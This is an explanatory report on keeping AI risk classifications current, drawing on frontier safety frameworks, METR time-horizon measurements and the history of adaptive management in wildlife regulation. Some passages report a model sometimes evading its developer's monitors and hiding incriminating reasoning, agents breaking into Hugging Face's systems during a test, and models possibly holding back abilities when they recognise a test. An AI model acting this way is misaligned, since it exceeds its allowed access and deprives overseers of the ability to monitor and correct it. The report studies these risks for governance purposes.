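# Designing AI risk governance that keeps up with changing capabilities

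## Why AI risk classifications go out of date

In February 2026, OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity capability. On 1 September, it rated a newer model Critical, the next level up (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

A risk classification is the level of risk an organisation assigns to a model or a use, and it determines which safeguards that model or use must have. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as limits on access, monitoring, security against theft or training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers such as OpenAI mostly classify whole models. Deployers, which use or build on models usually developed by another company, are more likely to classify uses. A deployer might classify the same model as low-risk for summarising meetings and high-risk for screening job applicants.

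Either way, the classification rests on a judgement about what a system could do when it was last assessed. The system or its surroundings then change. If the rating stays the same, people keep relying on safeguards meant for a less capable system. A rating that is too high also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

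### How frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards or decisions follow from the results. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a research organisation that tests these models, found twelve companies with such policies when it compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

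Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which the developer judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. To write one, the developer starts from a threat model, a plausible way an AI system could lead to severe harm, and works out what a model would have to be able to do for that to happen. It then tests its models against the description. If a model meets it, the policy requires better security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), restrictions on release, or a halt. All twelve policies cover safeguards on deployment, but only eight set conditions for stopping development.

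Each of the three best-known frameworks has a threshold for biological weapons, which makes the frameworks easy to compare on that risk. The details below come from the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical, which could for example help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. According to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

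A model reached a similar first threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy paired each threshold with "Required Safeguards" for deployment and security. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the first one for these weapons when its help to actors with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale, and the company responds with security and deployment measures.

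OpenAI measures how much a model helps against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines help keep ratings current because they prevent the threshold from rising as people get used to better tools. If either company instead compared each model with the one before it, a long run of small improvements could pass without any of them counting as significant.

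The frameworks themselves are less fixed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, and Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August. Some of the structure now has legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to add another. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets such rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

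### What changes the risk while the rating stays the same

The most obvious reason a risk classification goes out of date is the release of a new model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out only two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about twelve hours for it. That estimate is very rough (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours), but a deployer that switched to the new model and kept its old rating was assuming a lot without checking. A new model can also weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when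 testers told it to try. Reading the model's reasoning is then a less effective safeguard than before, even if the monitoring itself hasn't changed.

Further training changes a model before it gets a new name. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, and delayed certain larger reinforcement learning runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. By late September, OpenAI's position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. On that view, a test result applies to the version tested and becomes less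 useful as training continues.

Better prompting and better software around a model can raise what it can do without further training. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that before METR scores a model, it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses among several scaffolds (programs that give the model tools and run it in a loop) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Users can do the same after release, with more time and more people, so a test result is closer to a lower bound on what the model can do than an upper bound. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a commitment on elicitation.

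Tools and permissions work in much the same way. OpenAI's published results for Astra on developing software attacks came from a configuration with Daybreak Blue access, an access programme for defensive security work, and OpenAI notes that they do not describe the default product. The same model's practical ability therefore depends on a permission setting. Deployers often make similar changes, for instance when they give an assistant that could only read email permission to send it.

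Falling costs can also make a classification out of date. Customers who build on a model generally pay per token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used far fewer tokens. Unless the price per token rises to match, each attempt costs less, so an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts. A price cut has the same effect even if the model's abilities don't change.

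More users also mean more chances for somebody to misuse a system or stumble on a failure. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that only a limited set of organisations had Astra when it launched on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside software developers were due to get it "in the coming days". Astra was rated Critical both before and after this wider release. OpenAI does plan for differences in access, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, use by its own staff and public release.

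The usual design leaves out price and audience. The biological thresholds described above concern what a model can do, not what an attempt costs or how many people can make one. If a model becomes cheaper and more popular, the risk it poses rises even though its capability rating remains accurate. Testing the model more often will not reveal this. An organisation has to track prices and users separately, or build such factors into the classification from the start. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, partly takes the second approach by basing its risk categories on a model's intended use and degree of autonomy as well as its capabilities.

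### How fast capabilities change

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks it has to fall back on estimates.) It runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, for a task that takes a human time t:

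p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. As recently as January, METR (2026) gave the long-run doubling time as six to seven months. If ratings are reviewed once a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows tenfold between reviews, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months.

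The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimates for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The estimates for individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to how often an organisation should review its risk classifications,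 but a poor basis for deciding which side of a threshold a given model falls on.

The tests used to measure AI capabilities also become outdated. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it needed harder ones to keep measuring.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would only be a proxy for capability, and only in some fields. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software work. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A hospital or a bank can therefore learn fairly little about its own use of a model from a long horizon in programming, which is also not direct evidence of what the model can do in biology.

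Risk also depends on factors the number leaves out, such as who has access, what they want and which safeguards are in place. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) similarly notes that METR's chart doesn't measure the jobs AI could displace or the likelihood of an AI takeover. The 50% success rate may be useless to a deployer, since METR points out that some work is not worth automating below 98% reliability, but it may be enough for an attacker who can retry. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

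### The four tasks of a process that updates

Keeping a classification current consists of four tasks. Natural-resource managers do much the same tasks in adaptive management, where they deal with uncertainty by stating predictions, monitoring results and changing decisions based on what they learn.

Somebody has to notice a relevant change in the model, its tools, its price or the people using it. Organisations can prepare for this by setting trigger points, which are conditions that require an action such as a test, review, restriction or pause. Somebody then has to judge whether the old rating still fits, usually on evidence as imprecise as METR's. Finally, somebody with the authority has to add safeguards, hold back a release or, if the rating was too high, relax a restriction. Each task takes time. The lag can be measured from a change in capability to its detection, to its reclassification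 or to the arrival of matching safeguards. At the pace METR reports, the time horizon can double during a lag of under four months.

An organisation also needs to revise its own rules. It can notice, judge and act promptly and still go wrong if its thresholds are based on last year's dangers, or if its models have already reached the top level of its classification.

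## How adaptive management works and when it fits

Adaptive management grew out of fisheries and wildlife work, where managers had to set catches and hunting seasons for populations that nobody fully understood. *Adaptive management of natural resources* (Williams, 2011) identifies an early version in fisheries research from 1957. Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* and work by Walters and Hilborn introduced the name and framework in 1978. Walters published a fuller technical account in 1986. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2018) explains that he treated management as what engineers call a dual control problem, in which managers have to learn how a system works while running it.

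In adaptive management, a manager writes down what each option should produce, and why, before trying it. The result is then evidence for or against a particular explanation, so the manager learns something even when the option works. This differs from trial and error, in which a manager tries something and switches to something else if it fails.

### The cycle step by step

1. Agree on an objective that someone can measure. If there are several, such as more visitors and more species in the same park, decide how much weight each one has.
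2. List the available actions. They have to differ enough to produce visibly different results, or nobody can learn from choosing among them.
3. Write down rival models of the system. Each one expresses a different hypothesis about how the system works, precisely enough to give a number.
4. Choose an action and record what each model predicts will follow.
5. Monitor what happens.
6. Compare the result with the predictions, and shift confidence towards the models that came closer.
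7. Choose the next action, using both the latest state of the system and the revised confidence in the models. Then repeat from step 4.

Williams calls steps 1 to 3 the set-up phase, which also includes designing the monitoring and involving the people the decisions affect. Experts often disagree about how a system works, and a manager who waits for them to agree may never act. Using rival models lets the manager act now and reassess the models as results come in.

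### How the United States sets its duck seasons

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to regulate duck hunting since 1995. Much of the programme concerns mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. The agency uses their numbers to set the rules for two of the country's four flyways, or migration routes.

Biologists had long disagreed about what hunting does to these birds. If hunting deaths are additive, they add to deaths from other causes, so each bird shot means one fewer in spring. If they are compensatory, fewer birds die of other causes after the hunt, so the population loses less than the number shot. Biologists also disagreed about whether reproduction falls steeply or only slightly as the population grows. Combining the two views of mortality with the two views of reproduction gave four population models. The programme started each with a weight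 of 0.25.

Each year the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service chooses either a closed season or one of three preset packages, called restrictive, moderate and liberal, which differ in season length and the number of birds a hunter may take per day. It aims for the largest total harvest of these mallards over the long term, which requires keeping the population healthy. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* describes how an optimisation procedure works out in advance the best package for each combination of bird numbers, habitat conditions and model weights. Habitat matters because ducks breed better when the prairies have more ponds.

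Once the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has chosen a package, each population model predicts the next breeding population. Survey crews then count the birds from the air, and the Service gives more weight to the models that predicted well and less to the others. In its report for the 2022 season, the Service gave 72% of the weight to the models with additive mortality and more than 99% to those in which population size has a weak effect on reproduction. According to *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011), a shift in weight towards the models with additive mortality led to a more conservative harvest policy than in the programme's early years.

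The update uses Bayes' rule. Multiply each model's old weight by its likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the count that crews actually observed. Then divide by the total, so that the new weights add up to one:

new weight = (old weight × likelihood) / (sum of old weight × likelihood over all models)

In an example with invented numbers, an additive model and a compensatory model each start with a weight of 0.5. The spring count has a likelihood of 0.3 under the additive model and 0.1 under the compensatory one. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20. Dividing each product by 0.20 gives new weights of 0.75 for the additive model and 0.25 for the compensatory one. If the next year's count had the same likelihoods, the weights would move to 0.9 and 0.1.

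The weights only rank the models on the list, so they don't show when the right model is missing. Had the likelihoods been 0.003 and 0.001, the new weights would still have been 0.75 and 0.25, even though both models had failed badly. A similar problem may have arisen in the duck programme, where all four models under-predicted the change in the mallard population between 1998 and 1999. The Service suggested that all four might omit some significant factor.

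A later review, *A Revised Protocol for the Adaptive Harvest Management of Mid-continent Mallards* (Runge, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), tested the equation common to all four models on past survival and reproduction data. The equation's predictions were on average 10.8% higher than the aerial counts. The review also found that the method for updating the models' weights ignored some random errors, so the weights could change too much in a single year. Correcting both problems greatly weakened the evidence for additive mortality and for a strong effect of population size on reproduction. Part of what the programme appeared to have learned in its first seven years therefore came from errors in its data and methods.

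By the time of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), a single integrated model had replaced the four competing models for these mallards. It estimates how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly population size affects reproduction, along with the uncertainty in each. Given 2024 survey figures of 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, the best choice for the 2025 season was the liberal package.

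That choice was not new. Liberal 60-day seasons have been in place since 1995, according to Brett Leach of the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission. This limits what managers can learn from three decades of counts, because they have not seen the effects of a restrictive season during that time. Managers also have limited influence on duck numbers. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, scientists attributed yearly changes far more to habitat, particularly water on the prairies, than to hunting at current levels.

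### Learning on purpose, and revising the rules

In passive adaptive management, the manager picks whichever action best serves the objective and learns from the results. Leaving the hunting season liberal year after year is typical of this approach. In active adaptive management, the manager sometimes picks an action partly for what it will reveal, such as a restrictive season in a year when a liberal one looks safe. This gives up some benefit now to improve later decisions, which isn't always worthwhile. Johnson and Kendall (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, compared the two approaches for the duck programme and expected the passive one to do nearly as well, given the models, objectives and regulations then in use.

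Both approaches can leave the objective, the list of actions and the rules unchanged. Adjusting actions within fixed goals and rules is called single-loop learning. Revising the goals and rules is called double-loop learning, or institutional learning in Williams and Brown's terms. They observe that managers often change their objectives or options along the way, but usually ad hoc. They recommend interrupting the regular cycle occasionally to check each part of the process against criteria for changing it, and they suggest listing some alternative objectives at the start in case the original one stops making sense. In Florida, for example, alligator managers first aimed to prevent the population from declining. The population then grew so much that complaints about nuisance alligators increased, and the objective became to keep numbers within 25% of their 1980s level.

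The duck programme has revised its rules too. In 2003, the Service agreed to rule out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. Five years later it stopped counting Alaska's mallards as part of this population, so it had to lower the threshold. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million, but in simulations that threshold made closed seasons 70% more frequent in the two flyways. The Service chose 4.75 million, which performed like the original rule in simulations. Testing a new threshold by simulation before adopting it is good practice, and choosing it by its effect on closures was reasonable here because the aim was to keep an existing rule working under a new definition. If the danger itself had grown, however, the same reasoning could disguise a real loosening of the rules.

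Managers cannot decide what the objective should be from data alone. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, concluded that the greatest threat to the programme was unresolved value judgements, such as how to value and share out the harvest, and the lack of a good structure for debating them. Johnson, Boomer and Williams (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, credited the programme with making managers much more aware of social values, trade-offs and attitudes to risk.

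Williams also warns that learning becomes difficult when rules change about as often as the actions taken under them, so rules should change less often. If a manager moves the thresholds every time new results arrive, nobody can tell whether a different outcome came from the system or from the new rules.

### When to use the method

*Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2012), a guide published by the US Interior Department, describes the method as useful where a system responds to management but the effects of managing it are uncertain. The guide gives three questions for deciding whether to use the method: whether there is substantial uncertainty about what management does, whether it is realistic to expect to reduce that uncertainty, and whether reducing it would improve management.

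Adaptive management depends on some practical conditions. The decision has to recur so that the manager can improve later choices. A single decision can also work if the organisation carries it out in several places at different times, because it can apply lessons from the earlier places to the later ones. Monitoring has to be able to distinguish between the rival explanations. The manager also needs enough control over the outcome for the choice of action to make a visible difference.

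In *Adaptive Management*, Williams and Brown (2013) say a simpler approach is reasonable when managers already know what to do and what to expect, when effective monitoring is impossible, or when the results cannot influence later decisions. Even then, they advise keeping enough flexibility to change course. They also concede that adaptive management has relatively few success stories after 40 years.

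### How well AI meets the conditions

Decisions about AI recur, since a developer has to classify each new model and a deployer faces a fresh decision whenever it adds a tool or a permission. The uncertainty is also large. Unlike the managers of a continent's mallards, developers can copy the system they are studying, run it many times under different conditions and restore it to its original state. This makes active learning much easier. For example, testers can try several scaffolds to see which draws out the most ability.

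Many AI risk processes would still need additions to complete the whole adaptive management cycle. If a frontier safety framework consists only of testing a model, looking up which threshold it has reached and applying the listed safeguards, it lacks competing hypotheses, predictions and a comparison of those predictions with results. It resembles what Williams and Brown (2013) call conventional state-specific management, in which new data show what state the system is in but the manager treats the theory behind the rules as settled.

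To add the missing steps, a developer could start from a disagreement among its staff. Some might believe pre-release testing finds nearly everything a model can do, while others expect users with better tools to find much more. Before release, each group writes down the success rate it expects when testers repeat a dangerous-capability test with the best public tools six weeks later. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the predictions are 20% and 40%, and the repeat test gives 38%. The developer now has evidence that its testing falls short of what users can achieve. It can tighten access to this model and leave a wider margin when it classifies the next one.

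The speed of AI progress is a serious difficulty for adaptive management. Since 1992, the highest count of mid-continent mallards has been less than twice the lowest, whereas METR's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The duck programme is also slow to act on its data. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) supports the rules for the 2027–28 season, more than a year after the spring count. Duck managers can tolerate that delay because the population changes fairly little in the meantime, but an AI developer with the same delay would be applying safeguards chosen for a much less capable model.

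Part of the delay in the duck programme came from paperwork. Over eight years, the Service published its final annual rule an average of seven days before the season began. It changed the procedure in August 2026, as the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) explains. A memorandum will now set the hunting limits every three years, or sooner if a change is needed under the decision frameworks, while the yearly monitoring and harvest decisions continue. AI developers could similarly leave their published rules unchanged while reclassifying individual models as often as the evidence requires. That would also respect Williams's warning about pace, which is relevant because Anthropic and OpenAI have both been rewriting their frameworks in the same year.

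Most adaptive management also assumes that a system fluctuates around a stable pattern, so old observations remain informative. Williams calls the loss of that stability, for instance through climate change, a new and serious challenge, because the processes managers are trying to learn about are changing. He suggests tracking whatever drives the change, working within periods short enough for the system to stay roughly stable, or preparing a strategy for each of several scenarios. All three approaches can be adapted to AI. For example, a fixed version of a model with fixed tools provides a short stable period. When the next version arrives, the developer has to decide how much of its confidence in the previous version still applies, and it should assume less when the training or tools have changed more.

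Monitoring is also harder for AI than for mallards, because a model that recognises a test might hold back a dangerous ability or follow rules that it would break elsewhere. Repeating the test reduces random error but not a bias that affects every run. Runge and colleagues discovered the bias in the mallard models only by comparing aerial counts with separate predictions built from survival and reproduction data. AI developers similarly need evidence from outside the test, such as records of how a model behaves in real use.

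An organization's control over an AI model varies with its role. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access or withdraw the model, but it cannot do either to a competitor's model, or to copies of its own once the weights are public. A deployer can change what it allows a model to do, but often has little say over when the supplier replaces the model.

### When one mistake is too many

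Critics can object that learning by doing is unacceptable where a single error could be catastrophic. If a liberal duck season allows too much hunting, there are fewer ducks the following spring, and the Service can choose a restrictive season. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, a better decision next year does not undo the deaths. Adaptive management is usually justified by how it improves later decisions, but after an irreversible disaster there may be no later decisions to improve.

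Defenders of adaptive management can reply that an organisation controls the size of its experiments. It can give a model to a few trusted users first, withhold the riskiest tools, and widen access only if the results match its predictions. If they don't, it can return to the previous stage. It can also learn from capability tests, near misses and failed attacks instead of waiting for real harm. OpenAI's staged release of Astra followed this pattern. The reply is convincing for a model that stays on the developer's computers, and for risks that grow gradually with access.

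Adaptive management fails when a step cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall every copy. It also fails when a small step is as dangerous as a full one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test, before any public release stage could have contained them.

Small trials also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose trusted users complete 10,000 tasks without a serious incident. If the tasks are independent, a true rate of 3 incidents per 10,000 tasks would still produce a clean record about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 is roughly 0.05. At a million tasks a day after wide release, that rate would mean 300 serious incidents daily. These numbers are invented too, but for any clean trial of independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about 3 divided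 by the number of tasks. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because an organisation picks its early users for being trustworthy, and the people most likely to misuse the model arrive later. Where even one such incident would be intolerable, a clean trial is not enough to justify the next step, and the developer needs strong safeguards in place before taking it.

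## Why adaptive management programmes failed

Adaptive management has often failed even on problems that seemed to suit it, such as deciding how much water to release from a dam each spring. *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management* (Allen and Gunderson, 2011) concluded that attempts to implement it had failed more often than not. Most of the known reasons concern how organisations plan, monitor and make decisions, so AI developers and deployers could easily fail for the same reasons.

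### How few programmes completed the cycle

*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate and colleagues, 2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in a large database of scientific articles. Only 61, under 5%, claimed to put the method into practice. Those 61 described 54 separate projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Even these 13 varied greatly in whether they worked from a model of the system, kept monitoring and compared alternative actions. Most projects were also short.

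The 5% is not a success rate, because some of the articles only recommend adaptive management and don't report an attempt at it. The figure of 13 projects out of 54 is more worrying, because without monitoring results nobody outside a project can check whether its managers learned anything.

*Adaptive management: where are we now?* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2012) reviewed 187 relevant papers from 2009. More than half advocated adaptive management, usually in passing, and only 15 reported using it. On average, those 15 described fewer than five of eight components of the original method. The components most often missing were participation by outsiders and repetition of the cycle, although some projects were still in their first round. Nine papers claimed success and one reported failure, but none of the 15 compared its results with what a different approach would have achieved.

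In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997), Carl Walters, one of the founders of adaptive management, reported on 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had taken part in over 20 years. Seven led to fairly large management experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners could not find a practical experiment to run. The remaining exercises either ended with no visible product or never got past refining their models.

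Surveys of journals miss both successes and failures that nobody published. A manager who sets better fishing limits because of good monitoring has little reason to write an article about it. As for failures, Rogers, replying to Walters in *Managing Science/Management Partnerships* (1998), was glad to see problems familiar to many practitioners finally appear in print. Walters's own count avoids this gap because it includes exercises that produced nothing to publish, but it covers one person's cases, all from before 1998, which may not be typical.

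Some programmes have succeeded. Westgate and colleagues found a small but growing number of projects that applied the method effectively to complex problems, and the duck programme has run since 1995. The failure rate is therefore unknown. The evidence on how programmes fail is stronger, because reviewers, lawyers and managers independently describe many of the same faults.

### The nine pathologies

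Allen and Gunderson describe nine "pathologies and challenges" that can make a programme fail. They fall roughly into gaps in monitoring and learning, institutional inertia, and misuse of the label "adaptive management".

Three of the nine concern monitoring and learning: experiments on large systems are difficult, people suppress surprising results, and managers fail to use what they learn to change policy. Walters describes an expensive and poor experiment on the Columbia River, in the north-west of the United States. Dam operators released more water in spring to carry young salmon to sea faster, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost power production. Survival at sea, hatchery practices and habitat management were changing at the same time, so it would be hard to tell whether the extra water had affected salmon numbers. Walters suggested varying the flow deliberately, for example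 by alternating high and ordinary flows within two-year blocks, which would have made the effect easier to see and wasted less power. Similarly, if an AI developer tightens access, adds a monitor and retrains the model in the same week, and misuse then falls, it cannot tell which safeguard to keep.

Four more reasons for failure are forms of institutional inertia: programmes fail to involve the people affected, lack leadership, avoid hard truths because decision makers fear risk, or keep studying and discussing the problem instead of acting. In seven of Walters's cases, agencies that had not run an experiment continued to pay for data collection and increasingly complex models. An official at one workshop dismissed the workshop's simple models as "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace.

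But more detail often could not settle the question. For example, lake trout in the Great Lakes collapsed after fishing and the number of sea lampreys, a parasitic fish, had both risen sharply at about the same time. Models that attributed the collapse mainly to fishing could fit that history as well as models that attributed it mainly to lampreys, yet predict different results from controlling the lampreys. To distinguish between the two explanations, managers would have to change one factor and not the other.

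The last two pathologies are focusing on planning instead of action, and following a plan as a fixed prescription. Both let an organisation call itself adaptive without adapting. *Governing for Learning* (Johnson and Pine, 2026) describes a typical restoration programme of this kind. Nobody writes down alternative hypotheses, monitoring is underfunded, and no rule specifies what will change if the results differ from expectations. Years later, the programme has "data but no learning". An AI developer that publishes long evaluation reports could end up in the same position if no decision depends on the results.

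*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) counted mentions of 16 types of obstacle in 65 papers on wildlife management. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% lay in the management process itself, including unclear objectives, high staff turnover, poor monitoring and discouraging leadership. Another 13% came from the ecosystem, such as a flood that disrupts an experiment, and 14% from laws and institutions. How often researchers mention an obstacle may not match how much harm it does.

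Laws and institutions account for a small share of the problems, but they can block a programme completely. The barnacle goose went from threatened to the most abundant goose in Europe in three to four decades, helped by legal protection. That protection is still in place and prevents managers from setting a goal to reduce the population, even though hunters may shoot much less common species. Managers can see that the classification is out of date and too cautious, but they have no power to correct it. Månsson and colleagues also warn that step-by-step learning may be too slow where the environment changes quickly.

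### Promises to adjust later

*Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) reviews 53 American court decisions on adaptive management and finds that agencies often practised a reduced version, which it calls "AM-lite". In AM-lite, an agency approves a project, promises to monitor it and says it will adjust later if necessary, but leaves out the parts of adaptive management that would let it learn or oblige it to act.

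The university's summary of the research, *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (2015), gives three examples of plans that judges rejected or criticised:

- A plan for irrigation systems in California's Central Valley did not specify thresholds that would trigger extra protection if an endangered fish lost too much habitat.
- A proposal to end legal protection for the grizzly bear relied on vague procedures in case the bear's food supply shrank, with no indication that they would work.
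- A plan for dams on the Columbia River contained vague promises to take unspecified action under certain conditions.

Each plan committed an agency to paying attention, but none committed it firmly enough to a particular response. The wording of an AI policy can have the same defect. "We will monitor the model after release and strengthen safeguards as appropriate" would be true whatever the company did. By contrast, "if outside testers succeed on more than 30% of these tasks, we will restrict access within two days" can turn out to be false. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

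Agencies can also choose AM-lite deliberately. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), Fischman and Ruhl urged agencies to resist the temptation to use adaptive management to escape burdensome procedures, substantive standards and arguments with the public. But they argued that agencies could keep the reduced version, and that it could be an effective way to make decisions and survive judicial review if agencies designed and used it with more discipline.

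According to a 2018 memorandum from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, courts have tended to uphold adaptive management plans that describe in enough detail how the agency will monitor, at which thresholds it must consider particular actions, and what measures it will then use.

The 53 decisions are not a representative sample of adaptive management, because a plan reaches court only if somebody objects to it. An agency can also win in court with a bad plan, because American judges leave agencies considerable discretion and a plan can be specific about the wrong thing. The cases are still useful because a judge has to ask what the text obliges the agency to do, and someone reviewing a frontier safety framework can ask the same about the developer.

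Some of the vagueness comes from a real tension between adaptive management, which requires flexibility, and administrative law, which values transparency, public participation and final decisions. If an agency can change a plan whenever it likes, the public has little to hold it to. Agencies can reduce this conflict by writing down the conditions for a change in advance, so that people can examine and challenge those conditions before they apply.

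### Why informed people still delay

Johnson and Pine, who have both worked in the field, argue that the failures were a predictable result of what institutions reward, not of managers misunderstanding the method. People who admit uncertainty invite criticism, those who publish the reasons for a decision give opponents material to attack, and those who change course appear to concede that the earlier choice was wrong. Promotion makes the problem worse, because cautious and compliant people will eventually run an agency that rewards those traits more reliably than candour.

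Walters had made a similar argument about delay in 1997. Decisive action has immediate and obvious drawbacks, such as protests from affected industries and embarrassment if the policy disappoints. Delay is easier for the person deciding because it allows time for research, the problem may correct itself (ecological problems often do), and a successor may have to make the decision instead.

The cost to the organisation can look very different. Nuclear power plants on the Hudson River, in New York, drew in and killed fish larvae along with their cooling water, and experts disagreed about how much this harmed the adult population. Synchronising the plants' refuelling shutdowns would have tested the effect, for several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could cost up to $1 billion. If there was even a 10% chance that a court or legislature would order the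 towers, the expected cost of leaving things as they were was

0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million

On those numbers the experiment looks cheap, if it could show that the towers were unnecessary. But nobody knew whether the real chance was 10%, and the cost of the experiment was certain. An AI company faces a similar imbalance when it considers holding back a model. It would lose revenue immediately, and nobody could point to the incident that the delay prevented.

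Johnson and Pine argue from experience and present no new data. Ignorance clearly plays some part: Månsson and colleagues found managers who believed they were practising adaptive management when they were using trial and error, and Johnson and Pine say that confusion about the method is as common among senior administrators as among field staff. But the two explanations lead to different remedies. Training would be enough if ignorance were the whole problem, whereas Johnson and Pine expect it to have little lasting effect unless performance reviews also reward people for changing course on good evidence.

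They recommend both, along with three other reforms. Before calling a programme adaptive, an agency should confirm in writing that the problem suits adaptive management. It should update a record each cycle of its objectives, models, actions and results, and the reasons for any change, so that knowledge isn't lost when staff leave. It should also employ a dedicated decision analyst with no policy agenda, who keeps scientists, decision makers and the people affected working on the same question. Otherwise, researchers often take on the role, and they may have a stake in the answer.

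An AI company would make the corresponding mistake if it let the team responsible for launching a model also run the process for deciding whether the model's rating should go up. Even an honest team might find reasons to wait for one more test.

### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

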